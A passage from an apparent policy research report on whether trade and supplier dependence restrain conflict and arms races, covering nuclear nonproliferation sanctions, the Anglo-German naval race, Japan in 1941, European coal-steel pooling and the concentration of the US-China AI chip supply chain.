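If Martin and colleagues are right, a country that diversifies its suppliers weakens one of the restraints on conflict. If the country in the example shifts half of what it buys from the rival to other suppliers, the cost of war falls from 8.3 to about 7.95 per cent. Nearly all of that fall comes from buying less from the rival.

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. They calculate that American dependence on China over the past thirty years has made a dispute more costly for the United States. Reducing trade might let the United States make fewer diplomatic concessions, but both countries would then have less to lose and would be more likely to let a dispute escalate. Mayer and Thoenig also co-wrote the 2008 study and use a similar theory of bargaining, so the 2025 paper is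 more an application of the earlier argument than a new test of it.

Other countries could restore some of the lost restraint by threatening to cut trade with an aggressor. Simulations in *Can Sanctions Deter Wars?* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2026) suggest that credibly threatening Russia in 2021 with the sanctions it faced in 2024 could have deterred its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Such a threat works only if the aggressor believes it in advance, which a simulation can assume.

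The 2008 results may not apply to a technology race between distant powers. Martin and colleagues found extremely small effects for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart, and the United States and China are over 10,000 kilometres apart. *Geographic Proximity, Trade and International Conflict/Cooperation* (2006) also found that trade reduces conflict more between nearby countries. Lee and Pyun found the same for trade between two countries, but found that openness to trade with the world reduced conflict more between distant pairs.

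The model also treats goods from different countries as substitutes. If a factory needs one part from each of three countries, losing any of them stops production, and buying more from the other two doesn't help. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases trade with other countries might make conflict less likely. A second supplier of the same part would still make a break with the rival less damaging. The effect on restraint therefore depends on whether new suppliers can replace the rival, which a count of suppliers doesn't show.

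The effect of trade also depends on who would join a war. If the world split into two blocs that went to war, each country would also risk losing its trade with its rival's allies. The model then implies that freer trade everywhere makes a world war less likely but local wars more likely. Martin and colleagues say they can't test this directly.

### Does trade reduce arming?

These studies measure conflict, not races, so they would count a year as peaceful if two rivals doubled their arsenals without a dispute.

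Feng and colleagues come closest to measuring the fear behind a race. According to CSIS, they found that trade made governments less likely to regard each other as threatening competitors. That is encouraging, but governments can fear a rival without racing it, and companies can race even if their governments are on good terms.

There is little direct evidence on arming. Garfinkel and colleagues used data from around the end of the Cold War to test their prediction that countries arm less if they trade with their enemies but more if they trade with friends, and they describe the support they found as "suggestive". *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe* reports that Atlantic trade raised wages and reduced the size of European militaries. Higher wages make a large army expensive, but they would do little to stop a programme that needed a few hundred specialists.

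Seitz, Tarasov and Zakharenko (2014), in *Trade Costs, Conflicts, and Defense Spending*, estimate how cuts in military spending might spread. They calculate that an extra dollar of exports from South Korea to North Korea, caused by lower trade costs, would be worth about 74 cents to the world. The United States alone would gain 27 cents without taking part in the trade, because less hostility would let it spend less on defence. But they assume that trade discourages conflict and that governments arm according to the conflicts they expect. The calculation shows how large the savings could be if both assumptions hold, but doesn't test them.

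Causation may also run the other way. As Seitz and colleagues explain, Acemoglu and Yared (2010) argue that militarism raises defence spending and isolates a country from trade. Trade and arming would then move in opposite directions even if trade did not restrain arming.

There is better evidence that governments respond to each other's arms. Collier and Hoeffler (2002), in *Military Expenditure*, found that countries' military spending from 1960 to 1999 depended strongly on what their neighbours spent. If trade led one country to spend less, its neighbours might spend less too. Arming also tends to accompany escalation. Seitz and colleagues cite a study by Wallace (1979) in which 23 of 28 disputes between countries in an arms race became wars. This doesn't prove that the weapons caused the wars, since governments arm when they expect to fight.

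Even a clear link between trade and military spending would be weak evidence about races toward many dangerous technologies. Defence budgets pay mostly for personnel and conventional equipment. A private company's AI research doesn't appear in them, and a laboratory that engineers pathogens could cost too little to be noticeable there.

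## Studies of nuclear weapons programmes and dependence on suppliers

Nuclear weapons programmes are easier to study than most races, because historians can usually work out when a government began one and whether it succeeded. Many of the governments that considered a bomb also bought reactors and fuel from abroad, so their history is the longest record of whether dependence on suppliers keeps states away from a dangerous technology. That dependence was mostly one-sided. The United States could cut off Taiwan's reactor fuel, for example, but Taiwan could do nothing comparable. The record is therefore better evidence about stopping a technology from spreading than about slowing a race between equals.

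### Governments that live by trade

In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), the political scientist Etel Solingen argued that a government's interest in nuclear weapons depends on how it stays in power. Leaders whose supporters profit from exports and foreign investment need open markets and calm neighbours, and a weapons programme would endanger both. Leaders who rely on protected industries and the armed forces risk less by pursuing one.

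Solingen compared East Asia with the Middle East. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan grew rich by exporting and have no nuclear weapons, while North Korea closed its economy and built them. Iraq and Libya sought nuclear weapons under governments that distrusted foreign business, but Egypt lost interest in them as Anwar Sadat opened its economy in the 1970s.

Some evidence for her mechanism comes from Japan. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, officials in Japan's nuclear industry opposed even considering a bomb, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). They feared that considering one would endanger their plans to reprocess used fuel, which means extracting plutonium from it.

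American protection could explain much of the same pattern. Bell (2023) names West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the countries that the United States coerced or persuaded out of nuclear programmes. All except Sweden had a formal American security commitment at the time, so they had less need for a bomb and risked losing their protector if they built one. Egypt turned towards the United States in the same years that it opened its economy.

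South Korea started its programme while American troops and nuclear weapons were on its soil, so protection can't be the whole explanation either. The United States was withdrawing some of those troops at the time, and South Korea's government may have cared less about the protection it had than about how long it would last, much as leaders in Copeland's theory care about future trade.

India fits Solingen's argument less well. It began opening its economy in 1991 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998, though it had first tested a device in 1974. Openness may do more to stop governments from starting a programme than to make them give one up. Causation could also run the other way, because a government that plans to build a bomb has good reason to avoid relying on other countries.

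### Why the threat works best before a programme starts

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, narrowed the argument from openness in general to dependence on the United States. For *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014), he analysed countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start a programme after the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring sanctions against countries seeking the bomb.

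According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq, which depended very little on the United States, did so afterwards. Miller's later data also include Syria, another country outside American influence, which began a programme in 2000.

Sanctions have a much worse record against programmes already under way. Miller found in a 2018 book that they succeeded in only three of 22 cases, as Matthew Fuhrmann of Texas A&M University notes in a review for *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Miller's explanation is that the threat of sanctions deters the governments most vulnerable to them, so sanctions are mostly imposed on governments that can withstand them. Suppose ten governments each value a bomb at 50, and sanctions would make eight of them lose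 80 and the other two lose 10. If all ten expect sanctions, only the two start programmes, and they continue after sanctions are imposed. A count of the sanctions Washington imposed would show two failures and omit the eight programmes that the threat prevented.

In the inequality *pG* > *c* + *qL*, the new laws raised *q*, the chance that a government would lose its ties if it went ahead. This mattered most where *L*, the loss from a break, was already large. The laws also made the supplier's threat more credible, because they left the president less choice about carrying it out.

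Sanctions can still stop an existing programme if they come as a surprise. A dependent government may have started the programme before the threat of sanctions was credible, or it may have expected to lose only American trade before many other countries joined in. Fuhrmann gives Iraq, and Iran for a time, as examples of the second case.

The evidence for deterrence is less direct, because nobody can observe a programme that a government decided not to start. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also came into force in 1970, and the main exporters began to coordinate their rules in the mid-1970s through what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Fuhrmann points out that the periods after the treaty and after the American laws overlap too much to separate easily, but Miller found a similar pattern after accounting for which countries had ratified the treaty. A worldwide change also doesn't easily explain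 why dependent countries in particular became more cautious, though the treaty may have made the threat of sanctions more believable.

### Taiwan, South Korea and Pakistan

Taiwan and South Korea had both begun weapons programmes before Congress passed the sanctions laws. In the 1970s both also started building nuclear power stations, largely to escape their dependence on imported oil, and this made them dependent on American nuclear fuel.

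Taiwan imported over 80 per cent of its energy. At a 1977 meeting, most Taiwanese officials present said they had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon generate half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat, and Canada refused to sell it reactors unless it gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Solingen judged that the South Korean economy might have stalled after the 1973 oil crisis without American equipment and fuel for its first nuclear plant. According to Miller, both governments abandoned their programmes in the late 1970s.

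Besides using nuclear fuel as leverage, the United States threatened to withdraw military protection and aid. Miller thinks these threats played a key role, so neither case shows what losing nuclear trade alone would have done. Taiwan's restraint also didn't last. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States, which then pressed Taiwan to shut down a research reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons.

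Pakistan began its programme in January 1972, weeks after losing a war to India, and India's nuclear test in 1974 gave it another reason to continue. American sanctions in 1977 and 1978 didn't stop it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces, so it waived sanctions and sent military aid. Each country now depended on the other, which made the American threat less believable. Andrew Coe, another reviewer in the roundtable, adds that offers of aid also failed, because Pakistan expected to receive the aid whether or not it stopped the programme.

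Pakistan was less dependent than Taiwan and arguably had a stronger motive, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more. But it shows that a supplier can lose its leverage when it needs something else from its customer. The historian Jayita Sarkar lists other exceptions in the same roundtable, including waivers that let fuel shipments to India continue after Congress tightened the rules in 1978. She doubts that a policy with so many exceptions was as effective as Miller claims.

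A supplier also has to convince its customer that giving up a weapons programme will end the punishment. South African leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up their nuclear programme. CNAS (2019) notes that Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under crippling sanctions. This is the problem Copeland describes, in which a government that expects to lose its trade whatever it does gains little by holding back.

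### Civilian help that spreads the capability

A supplier gains leverage by selling reactors and training scientists, but the reactors and training can also help the recipient make bombs. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek and to acquire nuclear weapons. This was true even of help that people often consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor.

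Foreign help with training scientists and building a reactor makes a later weapons programme cheaper. Suppose a bomb would cost 100 for a country with no nuclear expertise but 60 for one that has received this help. If a new threat from a neighbour makes a bomb worth 80 to each country, only the second will build one, although neither may have wanted a bomb when the training began.

A country can also keep the nuclear capability it gained from a supplier after the supplier has lost its leverage. The United States gave Iran civilian nuclear assistance from 1957 until the revolution of 1979, including a research reactor in Tehran. By 1988, it had little nuclear trade with Iran left to withhold. A guest article for the Council on Foreign Relations describes how Iran secretly practised extracting plutonium from 1988 to 1992, using fuel it had irradiated in the Tehran reactor.

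Suppliers don't choose their customers at random, which makes the statistical finding harder to interpret. In a separate study of more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, Fuhrmann found that governments tend to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies. A country with dangerous enemies may want a bomb whether or not it receives civilian help.

Matthew Kroenig was one of four scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). In his own research, he has linked the spread of weapons to a narrower kind of help, the transfer of bomb designs and of technology for reprocessing fuel or enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons.

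### Energy programmes and their political costs

In a 2017 study, Miller examined whether nuclear energy programmes lead to weapons. He counted power reactors running or under construction rather than cooperation agreements, because more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 countries that began pursuing a bomb in or after 1954, only five had started an energy programme first.

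He also compared countries with and without energy programmes in several other ways:

| | Without an energy programme | With one |
|---|---|---|
| annual chance of starting a weapons programme | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| assessments that overestimated it | 15.2% | 48.1% |
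| years of pursuing a bomb in which the country faced American sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

Countries with nuclear power are richer and more industrialised, which may explain why the first row appears to support Fuhrmann. When Miller allowed for these differences, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 40 per cent higher for countries with a nuclear energy programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In seven of his nine analyses, the estimated effect was negative.

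These results rest on very few cases, as the 0.51 per cent in the first row represents only four weapons programmes. The 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the raw counts runs from slightly less risk with an energy programme than without one to nearly eight times as much. Miller's data therefore give little support to the fear that nuclear power commonly leads to bombs, but they can't rule out a substantial effect.

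Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they studied different kinds of help. Training and a small research reactor give a country useful knowledge without making its economy dependent on foreign suppliers. A network of power stations provides more knowledge, but it also needs fuel for decades. If this difference explains their findings, limited help may carry a greater risk of leading to a weapons programme than extensive help.

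Sweden's experience fits this explanation. In the late 1940s its planners set up an energy programme partly to produce plutonium for weapons. But their reactors used heavy water from the United States, and diverting them to military use would have violated the spirit of the supply agreement. By 1963 officials had decided that reactors using ordinary water and American enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States kept the fuel cheap to encourage such choices, and the fuel came with inspections. The historian Thomas Jonter, whom Miller quotes, concludes that Sweden became dependent on American technology "despite contrary intentions".

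French planners avoided dependence on foreign suppliers by choosing a reactor design that could produce plutonium for weapons without them. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, so nobody knows whether a more dependent France would have given in to such a threat.

The intelligence figures in the table come from 60 declassified assessments of 15 countries, which may not be typical of all the assessments analysts wrote. Analysts were less likely to miss progress when a country had an energy programme, but they also raised more false alarms, so they were only slightly more accurate overall. They were right about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for countries without one. A false alarm may do limited harm if it leads to more inspections, but far more if it leads to sabotage under the scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

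Governments can also avoid attention by doing without nuclear power. In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to build a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq instead secretly pursued uranium enrichment and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War interrupted it.

### What another technology would need

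This kind of restraint requires a supplier that can end the relationship without serious harm to its own interests and is willing to do so. Taiwan's supplier met both conditions in 1977, but Pakistan's did not after 1979.

The threat of a cutoff also deters a buyer only if no other exporter will supply it. Suppose a government values a bomb at 40 and would lose 100 if every exporter cut it off, but a single willing exporter could replace all the others. If each exporter has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing to sell, the chance that three all refuse is 51 per cent. The expected loss is then 51, which exceeds the value of the bomb and deters the government. With five exporters, the chance falls to 33 per cent and the expected loss to 33, so the government goes ahead.

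Having few exporters makes agreement easier but doesn't guarantee it. According to Miller, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programmes when he wrote, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Yet when President George W. Bush asked the group in 2004 to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that didn't already have it, the members couldn't agree (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). A larger number of exporters might still limit sales if they follow a common rule and punish those who break it.

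Scarce material lets a supplier keep its leverage after the first sale. A nuclear power station needs new fuel regularly, so each delivery gives the supplier another chance to object. A country that can enrich its own uranium no longer needs those deliveries. A method for making a virus creates no continuing dependence, because anyone who has the method can copy it and grow more of the virus.

As in the earlier trade examples, the threat also weakens if other governments might not discover the programme in time. Power reactors are hard to hide, but a country can more easily conceal a plant that enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that countries with modest technical skills could build such plants, and that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. For another technology, inspections could reveal a programme that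 has no conspicuous buildings, provided that inspectors could recognise dangerous work.

Nuclear suppliers had a further advantage, because they could allow nuclear power and forbid bombs. If ordinary civilian use of a technology could itself cause a disaster, allowing civilian use and forbidding weapons might prevent deliberate attacks but spread the hazard more widely.

These arrangements did not restrain the suppliers either. The United States and the Soviet Union both used fuel supplies to control other countries' programmes while building tens of thousands of warheads. They traded little with each other, and Coe attributes their cooperation to a shared interest in keeping their allies from getting nuclear weapons. If one superpower had let its allies build them, the other would have done the same, and both would have lost influence.

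## Historical cases of rivals that depended on each other

Nuclear suppliers could pressure their customers because the dependence was mostly one-way. Britain and Germany were closer to equals before the First World War, and their officials wrote down what they feared.

### Britain and Germany, 1898 to 1912

In 1911 the British and German empires accounted for 39 per cent of international trade and 53 per cent of the world's merchant shipping, according to *The Economic Relations of the British and German Empires* (Crammond, 1914). Germany bought 43.7 per cent of its imports, slightly more than in 1900, from the British Empire, Russia, France and Italy, all of which would soon fight against it. The share of its exports going to them fell from 48.1 to 38 per cent, but *Trends in German Trade on the Eve of World War I* (Econbrowser, 2024) notes that exports to Britain and its empire still grew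 in value. *Germanophilism in Britain* (Siak, 1997) describes how British and German companies also collaborated in explosives and armaments cartels.

The two countries raced anyway. Germany's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 aimed at a fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete and gave Germany a chance to catch up. Hurd (1915), in *The German Fleet*, a British book from the first year of the war, lists the large warships that each country laid down or planned:

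| Year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |

Britain went from ordering two ships to ordering eight after a new German navy law in 1908 and a panic over rumours that Germany was secretly building faster. Many historians of the Royal Navy now play down Germany's influence on British planning, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Until well after 1906, the Admiralty, which ran the navy, was more concerned with France and Russia. But Britain was cutting back before the 1908 law and quadrupled its orders soon after, so from then on this was a race in the sense used here.

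Trade gave both governments a reason to arm. The memorandum attached to Germany's 1900 law, which Hurd reprints, warned that one year of unsuccessful naval war would destroy the country's sea trade. A stronger enemy would need only to blockade a few ports, and could pay for the war by taking over Germany's customers. The memorandum proposed a battle fleet that even the strongest naval power could not attack without endangering its own position. By this reasoning, a fleet became more valuable to Germany as its overseas trade grew.

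British officials reasoned similarly. The diplomat Crowe (1907), in *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England*, wrote that Britain could not survive as an independent country without naval supremacy, partly because it relied on imported food. By 1900 imports supplied 58 per cent of the calories its people ate. Seligmann (2012), in *The Royal Navy and the German threat 1901-1914*, argues that the Admiralty first became alarmed because Germany might arm its fast merchant ships to attack British trade, not because of the German battle fleet. The British government helped to pay for the liners *Lusitania* and *Mauretania*, which Seligmann describes as luxury passenger ships built for conversion into armed cruisers.

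The German navy may have exaggerated the danger to trade to get money. From 1897 it ran a publicity office that planted newspaper articles and paid professors to speak in favour of the fleet, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The German Naval Office and Public Opinion* (1900). But Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral who designed the programme, had made the same argument in a private letter of 1896. In *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, he called overseas economic strength without naval strength "a hollow edifice". He also wanted ships for diplomatic leverage, and thought a few modern squadrons would make London's financial district respect Germany. Fear for trade was probably a real motive, but only one of several.

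Both sides feared losing access to the sea, which mattered for trade with the whole world. Losing each other as customers was a smaller concern, because Britain kept its market open to German goods throughout the race. In the inequality *pG* > *c* + *qL*, the loss *L* was large but the chance *q* of suffering it in peacetime was close to zero. Crowe suggests that Britain kept its market open partly because free trade made other countries more willing to tolerate British naval supremacy, so closing the market would have weakened Britain's own position.

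The fleet also increased the danger it was supposed to remove. As Germany built more ships, British planners prepared a blockade and economic warfare. German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), a draft memo from the German naval office, had predicted that Britain couldn't expand its navy at the same rate because it had to replace so many old ships. But Britain raised taxes and outbuilt Germany.

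Tight finances and army spending did more than trade to slow the Anglo-German naval race. The German government struggled to raise taxes, and Russia's growing army gave it a reason to spend on soldiers instead of ships. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg sought an agreement with Britain, and in 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin. The talks failed because Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, while Britain wanted fewer German ships. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction and Germany had 26, according to 1914-1918-online.

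Trade helped start the 1912 talks, because worried businessmen on both sides arranged them. Siak notes that financiers in London still opposed entering the war on 1 August 1914. Commercial ties had created opponents of war, but they had not stopped either side from building battleships.

### Japan and the United States, 1940 to 1941

Japan bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States, which could easily do without Japanese trade. Japan needed the oil for a war in China that the American government opposed. Washington tightened supplies in stages, restricting aviation fuel and then banning scrap iron sales in 1940. When Japan moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets. Historians disagree about whether he meant to stop all oil sales, but officials refused to release money to pay for any. Britain and the Dutch government in exile, which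 controlled the oilfields of the East Indies, also imposed restrictions.

The embargo gave Japan's leaders a deadline. At the end of July the head of the naval staff, Admiral Nagano Osami, told the emperor that oil stocks would last two years, or 18 months in a war. At those rates, a year of war would use as much oil as 16 months of peace, so the navy could wait only eight months if it wanted to keep enough for a year of fighting.

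The United States was also expanding its navy. In 1940 Congress had authorised a fleet about 70 per cent larger, which Japan could not match. Prime Minister Tojo Hideki warned a conference in November 1941 that in two years the armed forces would have no oil and ships would stop moving. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and then seized the East Indies.

These events fit Copeland's theory that states fight when they expect to lose trade they need. By the autumn, avoiding war no longer preserved Japan's oil trade, and conquest offered another source of oil. But the United States was prepared to resume trade if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina, so Japan's leaders had some control over whether the trade returned. Copeland's explanation works best if they doubted that American supplies would last even if Japan made concessions.

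Other accounts explain why Japan's leaders wouldn't withdraw from China to regain American oil. The army had seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937, while American oil was still available, and many officers wanted a self-sufficient empire. An army minister could also bring down a government by resigning. In October 1941 Tojo, then army minister, refused to withdraw troops from China, and the cabinet fell. Senior naval officers doubted that Japan could win a long war but were reluctant to say so, partly because expansion to the south justified the navy's share of the budget.

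Japan therefore refused to leave China more because of ideology and military politics than because of oil, though oil better explains why it attacked that winter and why it headed south. Nobody can know whether Japan would have gone to war later if the oil had kept flowing, since the American naval build-up would still have worried its leaders.

Gradual pressure also gave Japan time to prepare. It stockpiled oil, tried to buy more from the East Indies, and in 1937 began a programme to make synthetic fuel, which fell far short of its target. Critics of interdependence predict such efforts to reduce dependence, although Japan's war in China gave it another reason to want secure supplies. If the programme had succeeded, the embargo would have been less damaging and put less pressure on Japan to attack quickly, but also less pressure on it to leave China.

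### Coal, steel and nuclear material in Western Europe

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting all French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority. He said this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them in the European Coal and Steel Community, which operated from 1952 to 2002.

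French steelmakers needed coke (a fuel made from coal) from Germany's Ruhr region. The Allies had limited West German steel production to 11.1 million tonnes a year, but French planners expected the limit to be lifted and feared that German steelworks would then keep the coke for themselves. West Germany wanted to end the controls and be treated as an equal. Each government could therefore gain from a rule that bound both.

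The High Authority could forbid producers to charge foreign customers more than domestic ones, and it collected information about investment. These powers made it harder for one country to deny coke to another or to expand its steel industry unnoticed. But Schuman's claim was too strong, because each country kept its mines, steelworks and army, and could have taken back control in a crisis. When a coal glut developed in the late 1950s, member governments refused to give the High Authority the emergency powers it asked for.

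Sceptics reply that the peace owed more to American protection and fear of the Soviet Union. West Germany had no army until 1955, and American, British and French troops were stationed on its territory. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a plan for a shared European army. West Germany then joined NATO, the American-led military alliance, and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its soil. France and West Germany stayed at peace even though they had failed to pool their armed forces.

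American protection alone doesn't guarantee peace. Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952 and still came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. Commercial ties between steel companies don't guarantee peace either. French and German steelmakers belonged to the same cartel from 1926, but Germany still rearmed in the 1930s. Unlike the cartel, the Coal and Steel Community had both a public authority with legal powers and American troops nearby. The most likely explanation is that American protection made it safe for France to try sharing control, and that sharing control then made it easier for France to accept a stronger German economy. One case isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

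In 1958 the same six countries set up Euratom to control nuclear material jointly. Euratom legally owns the civilian fissile material in its member countries, and its inspectors check that nobody diverts it from its declared use. But joint control did not prevent members from making bombs, because Euratom's rules did not forbid it. A member can declare a military use, and France tested a bomb in 1960. France, West Germany and Italy had also discussed developing nuclear weapons together in 1957 and 1958, until Charles de Gaulle ended the project.

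### The Baruch Plan

The United States had proposed a stricter form of joint control in June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and had about nine bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a United Nations commission, suggested an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

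The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with nuclear weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control was set up. It abstained when the commission approved the American plan in December, and the plan went no further. Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949.

The Coal and Steel Community asked its members to accept similar obligations at the same time. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its weapons programme while the United States still had bombs. After destroying them, the Americans would still have known how to make more.

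Suppose the Soviet government valued an end to the American monopoly at 100 and thought it could achieve this with its own bomb at a cost of 20, for a net value of 80. Accepting the American plan would be worth 100 if the United States gave up its bombs and nothing if it kept them, so the Soviet government would need to be more than 80 per cent confident that the Americans would keep their promise. The American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations, are unlikely to have increased that confidence. The United States had a similar problem with the Soviet proposal, because it would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme.

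A fairer timetable might not have saved the plan. Stalin had already ordered an urgent effort to build a bomb, and he may have been unwilling to accept foreign inspectors on any terms. The two countries also traded little and had few other ties, so the failure is better evidence about unequal starting positions than about interdependence.

### Russian weapons uranium in American reactors

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had far more weapons uranium than it needed and little money to guard it. In 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that the United States buy some of it as reactor fuel. In 1993 the two governments signed an agreement that became known as "Megatons to Megawatts".

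Weapons uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, while most reactors need less than 5 per cent. Russian plants blended the weapons material with uranium of about 1.5 per cent. To make fuel of 4.5 per cent, for example, one tonne of weapons uranium needs 28.5 tonnes of the weaker material:

(1 × 90 + 28.5 × 1.5) / 29.5 ≈ 4.5

By the last delivery in 2013, Russia had converted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads at 25 kilograms each. The uranium yielded more than 14,000 tonnes of reactor fuel, which generated about a tenth of American electricity for much of the period. Russia earned roughly $17 billion from the deliveries.

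The programme survived disputes over price and several changes of government, probably because both sides benefited from each delivery. It also reduced the amount of material that thieves could steal. It did not end the nuclear arms race, which was already winding down when the two countries signed their first major treaty on cutting long-range weapons in 1991, but it made disarmament profitable for governments that had already decided to disarm. Russia kept hundreds of tonnes of weapons uranium, the plants to enrich more, and thousands of warheads.

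American reactors kept using Russian fuel after the programme ended. The last large American enrichment plant of the older type, at Paducah in Kentucky, also closed in 2013. Russia still supplied about a quarter of the enriched uranium that American reactor operators bought in 2022 and 2023. This dependence did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, but it did make the United States slower to stop buying the fuel. Congress didn't ban the imports until 2024, and it allowed exemptions until 2028 for operators that couldn't find another supplier. Russia responded by restricting its uranium exports to the United States.

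### How much these cases can prove

The naval race shows that heavy trade doesn't always prevent a race. It can't show how often trade does, because people forget the races that didn't happen. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals that trade heavily and 100 that don't, and heavy trade cuts the chance of a race from 20 to 10 per cent. We would expect ten races between heavy traders and 20 between the others. A historian who studied only the ten races between heavy traders would think that trade had failed every time, and would miss the ten it had prevented.

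Looking only at successes can also mislead. The Coal and Steel Community and the uranium agreement are famous because they worked, and both began when the governments already wanted better relations. A fair comparison would include rivals that considered such agreements and rejected them, and agreements that soon collapsed.

Documents from the time can show how leaders reasoned, which trade statistics can't. Tirpitz's private letter is stronger evidence of fear for trade than the navy's publicity, because he had less reason to exaggerate to a fellow admiral. But a sincere argument may not have decided the matter, and no document can show what Japan would have done if it could still have bought American oil.

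None of these cases involved private companies racing to develop a technology that could accidentally cause a worldwide disaster. A badly built battleship mostly endangered its own crew, and rivals could count each other's battleships during construction.

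## The AI supply chain between the United States and China

The United States and China can each cut off something the other needs to build AI. American companies design the best AI chips and have them made in friendly countries, while China refines most of the world's supply of several minerals that go into chips and data centres. Both governments have used this heavy dependence against each other. If mutual dependence can slow a race in AI, this relationship is the obvious place to look for evidence.

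### Who depends on whom

An AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre. Nvidia or another American company usually designs it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the circuits, a process called lithography. For the finest circuits, TSMC needs machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. TSMC then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. Three companies make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

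China is weak at these stages but dominates refining. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, and processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals needed for strong magnets.

Much of America's leverage depends on other governments. Project Ploughshares' 2024 article *Great Powers and the complex reality of AI innovation* notes that the Dutch government, with American encouragement, stopped ASML from exporting machines that Chinese chipmakers needed. China's refineries are on its own territory, so Beijing can restrict their output without another government's cooperation.

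The same article argues that interdependence describes AI better than a race does. One of its examples is the Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone whose AI modules and other electronics come from Nvidia and other American companies. Russia depends on these American parts but has kept using the drone in Ukraine, so the dependence hasn't restrained Russia much.

### Measuring the concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is a standard measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Four equal suppliers give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a single supplier gives 100² = 10,000, the maximum. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

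In a working paper of August 2026, Akimitsu calculated the index for each stage of AI production:

| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| use of frontier models | 19% (one developer) | about 1,150 |
| cloud computing | 63% (three companies together) | 1,410 |
| high-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
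| rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

The companies that sell AI models get most of the attention from regulators, but they are the least concentrated part of the supply chain. Suppliers of machines and materials are much more concentrated.

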